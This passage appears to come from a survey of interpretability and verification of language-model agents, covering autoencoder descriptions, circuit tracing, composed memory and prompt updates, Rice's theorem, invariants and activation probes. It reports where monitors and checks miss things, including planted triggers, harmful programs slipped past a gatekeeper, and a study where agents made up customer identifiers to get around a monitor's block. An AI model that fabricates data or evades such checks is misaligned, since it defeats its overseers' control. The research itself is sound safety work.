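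Explaining more variance didn't reliably mean producing more useful descriptions. Within each training run the two improved together, although the descriptions sometimes improved only slightly. On a classification test, the score for descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. But the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 explained less variance than those for two smaller Claude models and still did best on four of the five tests of whether its descriptions contained known information. The researchers caution that differences between the models make this comparison hard to interpret.

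To study confabulation, the invention of details in these descriptions, the researchers ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary text and had another model check each claim against the text. Broad claims were right more often than specific ones. For a passage about Korean historical records, a description correctly gave the subject as the Joseon dynasty but also named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Most false claims were similarly related to the text.

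Claims in the description at a passage's final token were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the descriptions at the tokens just before it. Deleting a true claim from a description also reduced the accuracy of the rebuilding more, on average, than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training while the variance explained kept rising, so a higher score is no assurance that a particular claim is true.

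All these checks test claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. An inspector usually wants to know what the model is planning or suspects, and there is no comparable record to check those claims against. The rules about themes and repetition may also apply to them, but nobody has shown that they do. Repetition could mislead if neighboring activations are so similar that the verbalizer makes the same mistake on each. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it could infer something from an activation that the original model never worked out.

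The descriptions showed little sign of hidden codes. The reconstructor did almost as well when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order or translated them into French. Information that the model can't put into words is a bigger worry. A model with a planted trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it, and a natural language autoencoder might then miss it.

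### How often circuit tracing gives an answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained 30 million features to stand in for the model's feed-forward blocks, then traced how the features influenced one another on a given prompt. Where the features failed to reproduce the original computation, they added an error node, which holds the difference and has no interpretation. They took the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them.

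On the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the tracing showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The model also used a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step on this prompt.

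"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. That fraction is their own judgment, which they call difficult to quantify, and the prompts were not a random sample of what people ask Claude. They say even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When they studied rhyming poems, they found features for a planned rhyme in about half of them. For the other half, their method can't distinguish whether the model didn't plan or planned using something their features missed.

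The error nodes guarantee that the traced version gives exactly the same output as the real model, so this match doesn't measure how complete the explanation is. *Circuit Tracing*, the accompanying methods paper, gives a more informative figure from a test on an 18-layer model. Weighted by their strength, 61% of the paths from the prompt to the prediction avoided every error node, compared with 37% for an older design whose features each wrote to only one layer.

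The two designs were about equally complete at each step, with scores of 0.80 and 0.78, but the new design's paths were shorter, averaging 2.3 steps against 3.7. If the scores are treated as the chance of avoiding an error node at each step, a 2.3-step path avoids all error nodes about 60% of the time and a 3.7-step path about 40%, which is close to the measured figures. Shi and colleagues also suggest that path length explains the difference. This implies that an explanation of a long chain of reasoning is likely to pass through something unexplained even when each step looks fairly complete.

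### The case that neurons are cleaner than believed

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated things. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the original evidence for superposition in image models and now thinks he misread it.

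His main figures come from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, in which he treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. By contrast, a project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

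Cammarata warns against relying on the exact numbers, which depend on what counts as one job and on how far into the weak activations an auditor looks. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. This weakens the case for universal claims. In a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, 2–4% would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles that nobody understands.

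The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), measured how much Qwen3.6-35B-A3B depends on strong activations. This model routes each token through a few of its many "expert" blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron studied, which let another model distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Predicting how strongly a neuron fires on each token is harder. Here the descriptions made it possible to undo 73% of the reversible damage from removing the neuron, though this figure applies only to strong activations.

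*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. A neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by one fixed vector, so its output can have a stable meaning even if its inputs vary. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who saw only the inputs would think the neuron mixed two unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

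The 90% and the 1% measure different things, so neither directly confirms the other, but they point in the same direction. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that neurons give circuits as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. If this holds up, part of the unexplained remainder came from the tools rather than the model. Neurons are the model's own parts, so using them leaves no reconstruction error in the feed-forward blocks. The fraction of variance unexplained there is zero before anyone has understood a single neuron, which is another reason not to treat variance explained as understanding. The weak activations, the undescribed poles, the attention blocks and the way thousands of neurons act together remain unexplained.

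The number of neurons acting together may be the hardest of these. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models in the Gemma 3 family need a smaller share of their neurons (21.5% against 37.9%), but they have so many more neurons that the largest needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Even if each neuron is readable, an account of one token's computation has more parts as models grow.

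A description of a model that works on common text may fail in unfamiliar situations, and testingthewaters points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) that interpretability is supposed to anticipate problems in those situations. Practical results so far are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search does, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

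### A feature that fires once in a million tokens

A small calculation shows how far variance and behavior can come apart. Suppose an explanation misses a feature that is active on a fraction p of tokens, and that leaving it out adds an error of squared size s whenever it is active. Let V be the average variance, the bottom half of the formula for the fraction of variance unexplained. The missing feature then adds about

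p × s / V

to that fraction. If the feature is active on one token in a million and its squared size equals the average variance, this comes to 0.000001. An autoencoder that would otherwise leave 20% of the variance unexplained leaves 20.0001% without this feature. No published comparison would notice the difference, and training gains almost nothing from learning the feature.

Suppose that at the one token where the feature is active, the model is choosing between approving a refund and asking a person to check it. The probability of approval is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the score for approving minus the score for asking. Without the feature, d is −3 and the model approves the refund about 5% of the time. The feature, which the explanation missed, adds 6 to d, making it 3 and raising the probability of approval to about 95%.

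Leaving out the feature would also barely change the average loss. It raises the loss by 3 at the token where the model approves the refund, which is a very large increase, but averaged over a million tokens the rise is only 0.000003. Such tokens aren't especially rare once a model does a lot of work. If they turn up at random, once per million tokens on average, and each run is 50,000 tokens long, about one run in twenty would contain one.

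Conversely, an explanation might leave out a direction that accounts for 15% of the variance but that later layers don't use. That omission would never change an action.

The fraction of variance unexplained is not the probability of unexamined behavior. To estimate that probability, someone would have to specify the behavior, sample the situations in which people actually use the model, and count how often the unexplained part changes what the model does. An explanation that leaves 20% of the variance unexplained might predict every refund decision correctly, or it might fail on the few decisions an inspector was looking for.

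## The argument that tools, memory and actions make a system harder to examine fully

The measurements of unexplained computation so far come from models answering a single prompt. The argument that adding tools, memory and actions makes the whole system harder to examine fully has four premises:

1. An agent's behavior depends on state outside its weights.
2. Tools, memory and actions multiply the states the agent can reach.
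3. An inspection covers a sample of those states, at one time.
4. Behavior in the unsampled states does not follow from behavior in the sample.

The conclusion is that the share of the system an inspection covers falls as the system gains parts.

The premise about outside state is hard to dispute, since an agent's action depends on what it observes and remembers as well as on its weights. But the premise doesn't show much by itself, because a chatbot's answer also depends on its prompt, which is outside its weights. The argument works only if tools, memory and actions cause problems that a longer prompt would not.

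### What tools, memory and actions each add

Tools bring outside content into a model's context. When the billing agent opens a bug report or a web page, whoever wrote it has chosen part of the model's input. An inspector can study how the model handles the current pages, but their owners can later edit them without changing the model.

Tools also add computation that happens outside the model. Suppose the agent writes a script that runs every night and refunds any payment that looks like a duplicate. The model's activations might reveal something about how it wrote the script, but the model isn't running when the script runs, so there are no activations to read then. To find out what the script will do, the inspector has to analyze it as an ordinary program.

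An approval can become outdated when an agent's memory changes. An inspector who approved the billing agent in March approved it with the notes it had then. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether updates that are safe separately stay safe together. They kept the weights of one model, Qwen3-32B, fixed and let established methods update its memory, prompts, skills and tools. No attacker wrote any of the updates. For each pair of updates, they ran the agent with neither, with each alone and with both. They counted a pair as eligible only if the agent was safe with neither update and with each alone, and if each update alone left it as useful as before.

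| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Unsafe together | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

The paper illustrates the problem with a prompt update that adds Bob to a group of authorized people and a memory update that adds a bank account the group may use. Each update is harmless without the other, but together they give Bob access to the account. The rates depend heavily on how the researchers built the pairs, so they aren't estimates of how often this happens to deployed agents. But they show that an inspector can correctly approve a memory entry that becomes dangerous after a later change to the prompt.

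Testing updates in pairs can also miss unsafe combinations. On AgentDojo, the agent was unsafe with 15 of 138 eligible sets of three updates, even though it was safe with every smaller combination of those updates.

Actions change the inputs that come next. If the billing agent deletes a file, every later step takes place in a repository without that file. An inspector who replays recorded inputs will therefore miss the situations the agent would have created for itself. Mistakes can also accumulate. Suppose an agent makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while its situation is familiar, and that one mistake leaves it in an unfamiliar situation where it gets every remaining step wrong. Over T steps, the expected number of wrong steps is at most

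ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2

With ε = 0.001 and T = 50, this is about 1.3, compared with 0.05 if mistakes had no effect on later steps. The 1.3 figure is a worst case, and an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do much better.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, suggests that a similar process could explain an odd result with safety monitors. In one study, a monitor blocked up to 94% of the forbidden actions that agents attempted, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. When agents couldn't proceed legitimately, they made up customer identifiers to get around the block. A refusal from the monitor is also an input, and perhaps one that the agents had rarely encountered in training. Nobody has tested this explanation or replicated the figures.

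### Counting trajectories

Suppose an agent has 20 kinds of tool call, and each call can return 10 results that an inspector could tell apart. Each step then has 20 × 10 = 200 possibilities, so a run of 50 steps has

200^50 ≈ 10^115

possible trajectories. An inspector who read a trillion of them would have covered one in 10^103.

A plain chatbot with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already has this many possible prompts of just 23 tokens, so the number is less impressive than it looks. The model inside the agent also still computes the same function from text to text. Whatever a tool returns reaches the model as more text, which somebody could in principle have typed into a chatbot. But tools, memory and actions do make it much easier for long and strange inputs to arise without anyone choosing them, and they let a run have effects that continue after it ends.

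Most of the trajectories are also equivalent. If the agent reads two files before changing either, the order of the reads usually doesn't matter. Two histories are equivalent for a given claim if the same later events would always lead to the same results relevant to that claim. An inspector needs to check only one history from each equivalent group.

Take the claim that the agent never refunds the same order twice. Suppose the refund tool flags each order it refunds and refuses any order already flagged. For a single order, the only part of the history that matters is whether the order has been flagged. Checking the 200 possibilities for a step in both cases takes 400 checks, which cover all 10^115 trajectories.

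Other claims have no known short summary. For example, whether the agent will ignore a test failure it has reason to think is new depends on what it has read, and attention allows any earlier token in the context to affect the next one. In the bug-report example, one line in the notes file could have led the agent to leave the refund test alone. The number of states that matter therefore depends on the claim, and the number of trajectories is only an upper limit.

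A random sample of runs can estimate how often something goes wrong no matter how many possible trajectories go unsampled, just as a poll of a thousand people works about as well in a large country as in a small one. But a sample gives little information about very rare failures, and it is representative only while conditions stay the same, which new memories and the agent's own actions both change.

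### A language model with memory is a general computer

A result from computability theory shows that an agent is not generally guaranteed to have a short summary of its history that would make checking feasible. Schuurmans (2023) showed in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that an existing language model connected to unlimited external memory can carry out any computation a computer can.

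Without such a memory, a deterministic model that reads a bounded number of tokens is a finite automaton, meaning a machine with a finite number of possible situations and a fixed response to each. Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, to a memory that stores values under names, and ran it in a loop:

1. A small program fetches the prompt stored under the name "op".
2. It fills in any stored values that the prompt refers to.
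3. The model responds, always choosing the most probable next token.
4. The program finds the assignments in the response and stores them, usually including a new prompt under "op".
5. The loop repeats until "op" contains the word "halt".

The system simulates a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes one symbol at a time on an unlimited tape. A universal one can simulate all the others. The machine Schuurmans chose has 15 states and two symbols, and each state has its own prompt. In state A, for example, if the machine reads a 0, it writes a 0, moves one place right and switches to state B. There are 30 combinations of state and symbol, but one state ignores the symbol, which leaves 29 prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29, and the model answered each correctly. If the memory matches the machine's tape before a cycle, a correct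 answer makes it match afterward, so the simulation is exact however long it runs.

The construction was fragile. Schuurmans couldn't get the model to handle if-then-else instructions reliably and had to use if-then instructions instead. The small program that parsed the outputs also did some of the computation. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) removed that program. With a single system prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro applied 2,027 rules correctly. Each output is added to the end of a sequence that can grow without limit as the model's context window moves along it.

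In the 2023 system, the contents of memory work as a program. Someone who knows how the model responds to all 29 prompts knows everything the model will ever do there, but still can't say in general whether a given run will finish, because that depends on what is in memory. Understanding every step completely can therefore leave the system's long-run behavior unknown.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

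Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. The proof adapts easily to an agent with unlimited memory.

No checker can take any agent, including its initial memory, and always determine correctly whether it will ever issue a forbidden refund. If such a checker existed, we could use it to find out whether any given computer program finishes. We would set up an agent's memory so that the agent simulates the program step by step and issues the refund if and only if the program finishes. But Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program, because someone could write a program that runs the procedure on itself and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts.

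Confirming a violation is easier than confirming its absence. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that must approve each one before it runs. If a program will take a forbidden action, the gatekeeper can confirm this by running it for long enough. But no set of rules backed by checkable evidence can approve every safe program and reject every unsafe one. One example program searches for an even number above two that isn't the sum of two primes, and takes the forbidden action if it finds one. The program is short and readable, but it is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in mathematics, is true.

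These results rule out a single procedure that works for all programs, but not a proof about one system. Programmers regularly prove things about particular programs, even though Rice's theorem applies to ordinary software too. Tools and memory make a language model like any other general-purpose computer in this respect, so the theorem is no reason to think agents are harder to verify than software in general. The extra difficulty comes from the neural network inside the agent's loop, which nobody can read.

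Real memory is also finite, and for a finite system such questions are decidable in principle. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so if it runs for more than 2^m steps without doing anything forbidden, it must be repeating itself. This is of limited practical help, because even a 25-kilobyte notes file has 200,000 bits, or about 10^60,000 possible contents. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker which is always right needs on the order of 2^m steps for some programs. Limiting how long the programs run doesn't allow a shortcut either, because in the worst case an always-correct check takes about as long as running the program until the limit.

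The worst case may be rare. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe, and tested each by running it for a fixed number of steps. Among the longest programs, the eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe ones, but the 128-step test missed none at any length. These rates don't carry over to programs that an agent writes for a purpose, because those aren't random. If the agent were trying to get a harmful program past the gatekeeper, the worst case would be the relevant one.

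Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes a much stronger claim in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, arguing that no algorithm can determine from a system's current safety certificate whether it will still be safe after modifying itself. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed, finite system can be checked, but concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing in any meaningful way. An agent rewriting its own notes would be a mild case of self-modification.

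Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm works for every system, but it doesn't imply the broader conclusion. A designer can choose a system for which a proof exists. If the billing agent can change its notes but not the refund tool's code, the rule against refunding an order twice still holds however the agent rewrites its notes.

### Text is easier to read than activations

Some added parts make a system easier to examine because they replace computation that nobody can read with text that people can. They are exceptions to the argument's assumption that adding parts leaves more to examine. Suppose the billing agent has to add up 40 partial refunds. A model without tools does the sum in its activations, and an inspector might need a circuit study to find out how. If the agent writes and runs one line of code instead, anyone can read the code, run it again and check the total.

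Text memory has a similar advantage, since a person can search a notes file for the word "refund" without training a probe. A log of tool calls shows exactly which commands ran. But these records may not fully reflect the model's reasons for what it did.

This reply depends on the design of the agent. Hu and colleagues distinguish memory stored as text or other discrete units from memory stored in a model's parameters and from latent memory, which is stored as internal vectors. Replacing a text file with latent memory would remove this advantage in readability. Reading also takes time, and people read ten thousand log entries less carefully than ten. The argument is therefore wrong that every new part reduces coverage, but right that people don't necessarily read more when more material is readable.

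### Properties that every step preserves

The same weights run at every step, which suggests a way to cover long runs without examining them one by one. An inductive invariant is a property that holds at the start and that no step can break. Let s be the state of the whole system, including its memory and environment, and let I(s) mean that the property holds in that state. The proof needs two things:

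- Start: I(s₀) is true.
- Step: if I(s) is true, then I(s′) is true for every state s′ that one step can lead to.

It follows that I is true after every step of every run. The number of trajectories no longer matters.

Suppose the company wants to guarantee that it never refunds more than a customer paid. Let p be the amount paid for an order and r the amount refunded so far. The invariant is r ≤ p, and it holds at the start because r is 0. The refund tool accepts a new refund of x only if x ≤ p − r. After the refund the total is r + x, which is at most p. The proof uses no facts about the model, so it holds for any weights and any notes file, even one written by an attacker. But it assumes that the agent has no other way to pay money out and can't edit the tool or its records. The tool must also handle one request at a time, since two simultaneous requests could both read the old value of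 r.

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies this style of reasoning to tool calls in general. Each tool t has a contract, written {P} t {Q}. The precondition P must hold before the agent may call the tool, and the result must satisfy the postcondition Q before the system adds it to a store of trusted facts. The contracts didn't make the agents less useful. With GPT-5.2 on one set of benchmark tasks, ToolGate completed 91.8%, compared with 88.5% for the best alternative tested. But the postconditions check properties such as format, type and range, so a false customer balance in the right format could pass all of them and enter the store as a trusted fact.

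Invariants work best for claims about what tools allow, which can be proved without understanding the model. Proving the step condition for a claim such as "the agent never deceives its users" would mean showing that the network doesn't deceive in any context that satisfies the invariant. One such proof would cover runs of any length, because the weights don't change. But it would require a complete understanding of a single step, at least with respect to deception, and the evidence on individual models suggests that nobody is close to that. The reply does establish that longer runs need not add a new difficulty if someone can solve the problem for one step.

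Schuurmans's proof is an induction of this kind, and it succeeded for a 540-billion-parameter model because the model only saw 29 prompts. But its invariant, that the memory matches the simulated machine's tape, doesn't establish whether the machine will halt. Rice's theorem implies that no general method can find a suitable invariant for every safe system.

### Restricting the state by design

Designers can also limit what an agent can reach. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, built a tool that checks a language model's decisions exactly in small simulated environments. In one, the model must cross an icy four-by-four grid without falling into a hole. Each prompt gives only the model's current position, so there are at most 16 different prompts. The tool prompts the model for a move in every position it can reach,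 maps where those moves lead and computes the exact probability of each outcome.

This works because the model has no memory. If it also saw its previous four positions, there would be up to 16^5, or about a million, prompts. Most would be impossible because each move leads to a neighboring cell, but the number of possible prompts would still grow quickly with the length of the history. The method also requires a complete model of the environment, which nobody has for a company's software, its customers and the internet.

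Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, draw a similar lesson from Rice's theorem. They argue that because no general method can check whether an arbitrary finished model is aligned, developers should build systems from operations already proved to be aligned and ensure that the systems always halt. Nobody has shown how to build a system with the abilities of a modern language model this way.

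Less drastic restrictions are already practical. Some agents retrieve memory only once, at the beginning of a task. If the store is also read-only during the run, an inspector can check in advance what the agent will remember throughout the task. Operating systems use a comparable approach for small programs called kernel extensions. A verifier admits only those it can prove safe, so it rejects some that are harmless.

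Such restrictions can make systems much less useful. Pérez-Acle classified every possible machine of a simple type with three to five states and compared the results with a crude rule that admits only machines containing no forbidden action. The rule admitted no unsafe machines, but it admitted only 72% of the safe machines with three states and 47% of those with five. Better rules would admit more, although Pérez-Acle proves that for general programs, any set of rules that admits no unsafe programs also excludes infinitely many safe ones.

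Language-model agents are hard to restrict because companies buy them for open-ended work. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found no method that both covers whole plans and scales to plans an agent makes up as it goes. Methods that check a plan in advance need a fixed set of possible steps. Runtime monitors can handle new steps, but they can't judge actions that the agent hasn't generated yet.

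### When harmless steps add up to harm

An inspector can't replace the invariant in an inductive argument with a check that each step is harmless, because the same step can be harmless in one context and harmful in another.

Suppose the billing agent notices that refund requests sometimes time out, and makes the program retry them automatically. This is safe because each retry carries the same ID as the original request, and the payment service ignores duplicates. In a later session, the agent fixes a confusing log by giving every attempt its own ID. This would be safe if the program sent each request only once. But after both changes, a request that times out can go through three times under three IDs, so the customer gets three refunds. A reviewer who checked each change separately against the original program could correctly judge each one harmless.

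The earlier invariant wouldn't necessarily catch this, because an invariant covers only the conditions somebody thought to include. If the customer paid $100 and was due a $20 refund, three refunds would total $60, which is still less than the amount paid.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a minimal formal version of the problem, in which the only way to produce a forbidden outcome is to combine two capabilities. A system with either capability alone can never reach that outcome, but a system with both can. Spera notes that security researchers have known about this for decades, for example when attackers combine two minor permissions into a major one. Of 900 recorded runs from public collections of multi-tool tasks, 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier results at once. These were ordinary dependencies, such as needing both a flight and a hotel before issuing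 an itinerary, so the figure shows that the structure is common but doesn't measure how often it causes harm. Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on the method.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that putting interpretable pieces together in a way that someone understands doesn't necessarily produce an interpretable system. Wentworth understands how transistors work, how to wire them into a processor, how to write a compiler for that processor and how to program a neural network that runs on it, but none of this explains what a trained network is doing. Wentworth also points out that a person could supervise every logic gate in a computer and confirm that each one behaves properly without doing anything to stop the program from being malicious.

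An inspector could understand a fully explained circuit, a readable notes file and a documented set of tools, and still not know what the agent that combines them will do next month. Schuurmans's system is an especially clear example, because the model's part in it is just 29 known responses.

Critics replied that people routinely build complicated systems from understandable parts. A well-designed payment program has thousands of functions, and engineers can predict what it will do because its parts interact only through narrow, documented interfaces. This is a fair point, and Wentworth's example doesn't contradict it. The example shows that understanding the parts isn't always enough, but leaves open whether careful design can make it enough. The disagreement is mostly about interfaces. The parts of an agent communicate largely in natural language, which some researchers consider a good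 interface and Wentworth considers a very leaky one. For example, a note that a test is "safe to ignore" has no type, no expiry date and no list of the conditions under which it is true.

Wentworth also describes a case where good behavior might carry over from the parts to the whole. If capable, well-intentioned agents can each model the entire system, they could predict which of their actions would cause trouble and avoid them. Similarly, a model that saw both changes to the refund code might notice that they conflict. But the billing agent made the changes in different sessions, so it would have to find the first one in its notes or in the code and recognize that it mattered.

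Checking every combination of an agent's saved items in advance soon becomes impractical. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, an agent with n saved items in each of three components, such as memory, prompts and tools, has 3n² + n³ combinations that draw on at least two components. That is 1,300 combinations with 10 items per component and about a million with 100. At 100 items per component, one new memory entry adds 10,200 more.

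Zhang and colleagues therefore built a monitor that keeps a map of items that might interact and checks a combination only when the agent is about to act on it. The monitor checked between 20% and 34% of the agent's proposed actions and reduced the rate of unsafe combinations to at most 1.27% on the three benchmarks. The result suggests that an inspector can prevent most failures of this kind without examining every combination. But a language model helps decide which items might interact, so the monitor may never check a conflict that the model fails to anticipate.

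## What researchers find when they look inside a model while it acts

Even without checking every combination of notes, prompts and tools, an inspector can read a model's activations at the steps where it acts. In studies so far, researchers using simple probes have usually found a usable signal in these activations, but it can weaken or even reverse when the prompt format or the conversation changes. Circuits and sparse autoencoders have carried over less well. Most of this evidence comes from small open models or transcripts that researchers replayed afterward.

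### Signals before a tool call

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, tested whether activations show that an agent's next step requires a tool. They used OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and a dataset of multi-step tool use from NVIDIA. They cut each record off just before a step, ran the model on the rest, and averaged its activations over the last 32 tokens. They turned these averages into features with public sparse autoencoders, then used a probe on the features to predict whether the step needed a tool. Another probe predicted whether the tool action's risk was low (looking something up), medium (writing a file) or high (sending an email or running a command).

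Baselines are very important for interpreting these results. Tatsat and Shater also trained probes directly on the activations, and their counts of each kind of step show what always guessing the same kind would score.

| Accuracy on held-out steps | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool needed: always guessing yes | 52% | 51% |
| Tool needed: probe on autoencoder features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
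| Tool needed: probe on raw activations | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Risk: always guessing low | 89% | 87% |
| Risk: probe on autoencoder features | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Risk: probe on raw activations | 94.0% | 96.3% |

The internal signal for whether a tool is needed is real. The risk probe on autoencoder features looks accurate mainly because most actions are low risk. It missed about three in ten high-risk actions on both models.

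Tatsat and Shater prefer the autoencoder features despite the lower accuracy, because an auditor can see which features contributed to a warning. But an auditor can learn little about why the agent needs a tool from the top tool-need features for GPT-OSS, which had labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language". Deleting the ten highest-ranked features changed four of ten predictions. The test changed only the probe's input, so it doesn't show that the model uses those features to make decisions.

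The probe's labels record whether the dataset's reference answer used a tool at a given step, which can differ from what the model is about to do. In 760 replayed episodes, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 34% of the steps that needed one. The probe flagged about three quarters of these omissions, almost the same as its 74% detection rate over all tool-requiring steps in the test set. It therefore seems to track whether the task needs a tool, regardless of whether the model is about to call one. This makes the probe useful for catching omissions, but weak evidence about the model's intentions.

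Tatsat and Shater then applied the probes, without retraining them, to another benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The tool-need probe agreed with the labels on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma, which they take as evidence that the signal transfers. But about 88% of these steps needed a tool, judging from the error rates they report for the two models, so a monitor that always answered "tool needed" would have matched the GPT-OSS probe and beaten the Gemma one. The probe might still rank steps usefully, but these figures don't show that it does. The risk probe transferred worse, agreeing with the labels less than half the time. In one stock-trading episode, it rated all five steps high risk, including one that only looked up account information.

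### Web agents that invent page elements

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) applied several methods to one failure in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* Their agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, worked on live websites. At each step it had to choose from a list of the actions available on the page. Over 300 episodes, 32.6% of its 2,071 actions weren't on the list. For example, when the task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the CarMax site, the agent tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list. Clicking "Shop" would have been a valid action.

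A probe on the last token of the prompt could predict these invented actions before the model had written anything. Its AUC was 0.80, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen invented action higher than a randomly chosen valid one 80% of the time (chance is 50%). The signal grew stronger as the model began to write the action.

The researchers also steered the model by changing its activations along a probe's direction. This corrected as many as 85% of the invented actions but turned 7% of the valid ones into invented ones. At those rates, the share of invented actions would fall from 32.6% to about 10%, a large practical gain that researchers could get without having to know why the failure happens.

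The gain depended on the prompt format. When the researchers changed the list of actions from JSON, a structured data format, to a numbered list with the same information, the probe became much less accurate and the steering lost much of its effect. A developer might make a change like this in a routine update to the harness, and an inspector would then have to validate the probe again.

Attempts to find a circuit were less successful. In the GPT-2 study of names, researchers could compare nearly identical sentences, but two steps of a web agent usually involve different pages and histories. Aghzal and colleagues tried to build matching pairs by deleting the valid action the agent had chosen. The agent then invented an element in only 38% of cases, and after a single step the two runs had diverged too much to compare.

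The part of the prompt that mattered also varied. Corrupting the activations for the action list could change the agent's choice, but in about half of the valid steps the agent had used the same element earlier and could recover it from its own history. Someone who studied only the action list would have explained those steps incorrectly.

No small group of components accounted for the failure either. The best combined change to attention heads and feed-forward blocks corrected 8.9% of the invented actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. Disrupting a single component could make the model produce invalid actions, but these were garbled strings, unlike the plausible names it invented without interference, such as "Search make, model, or keyword".

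Aghzal and colleagues also tried a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text. The features that best separated invented from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words. The researchers suggest that ordinary text may not teach an autoencoder features for things like keeping track of a goal. That is plausible, but they tested only one autoencoder, at one layer. An autoencoder trained on agent runs might do better.

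### What a statistical guarantee covers

A run that ends in failure can contain many good steps, so labeling every step by the final result gives a probe bad training data. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, developed a way to label individual steps and bound the labeling errors. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an older open model from Meta, to perform simple science experiments in ScienceWorld and household chores in ALFWorld, both text-based simulations.

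The method works as follows:

1. From a given step, let the agent continue the task several times and average the final scores. This average is the step's reward, r.
2. Compare r with the rewards of a calibration set of successful steps and a calibration set of failing steps.
3. Label the step a success or a failure if the comparison is clear enough.
4. Train probes to predict these labels from the activations, with a separate probe for each layer and each position in the run.

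The comparison uses two numbers. With n successful and m failing calibration steps:

p(success) = (successful steps with reward at most r, plus 1) / (n + 1)

p(failure) = (failing steps with reward at least r, plus 1) / (m + 1)

The rule labels a step a success if p(success) is at least 0.1 and p(failure) is below 0.1, and a failure if the reverse is true. If both are at least 0.1, or both are below it, the step gets no label. For example, suppose there are 99 successful and 99 failing calibration steps, and a new step has a reward of 0.2. If 4 of the successful steps scored 0.2 or lower, p(success) is 5/100, or 0.05, because the count includes the new step. If 39 of the failing steps scored 0.2 or higher, p(failure) is 40/100, or 0.40, so the rule labels the new step a failure.

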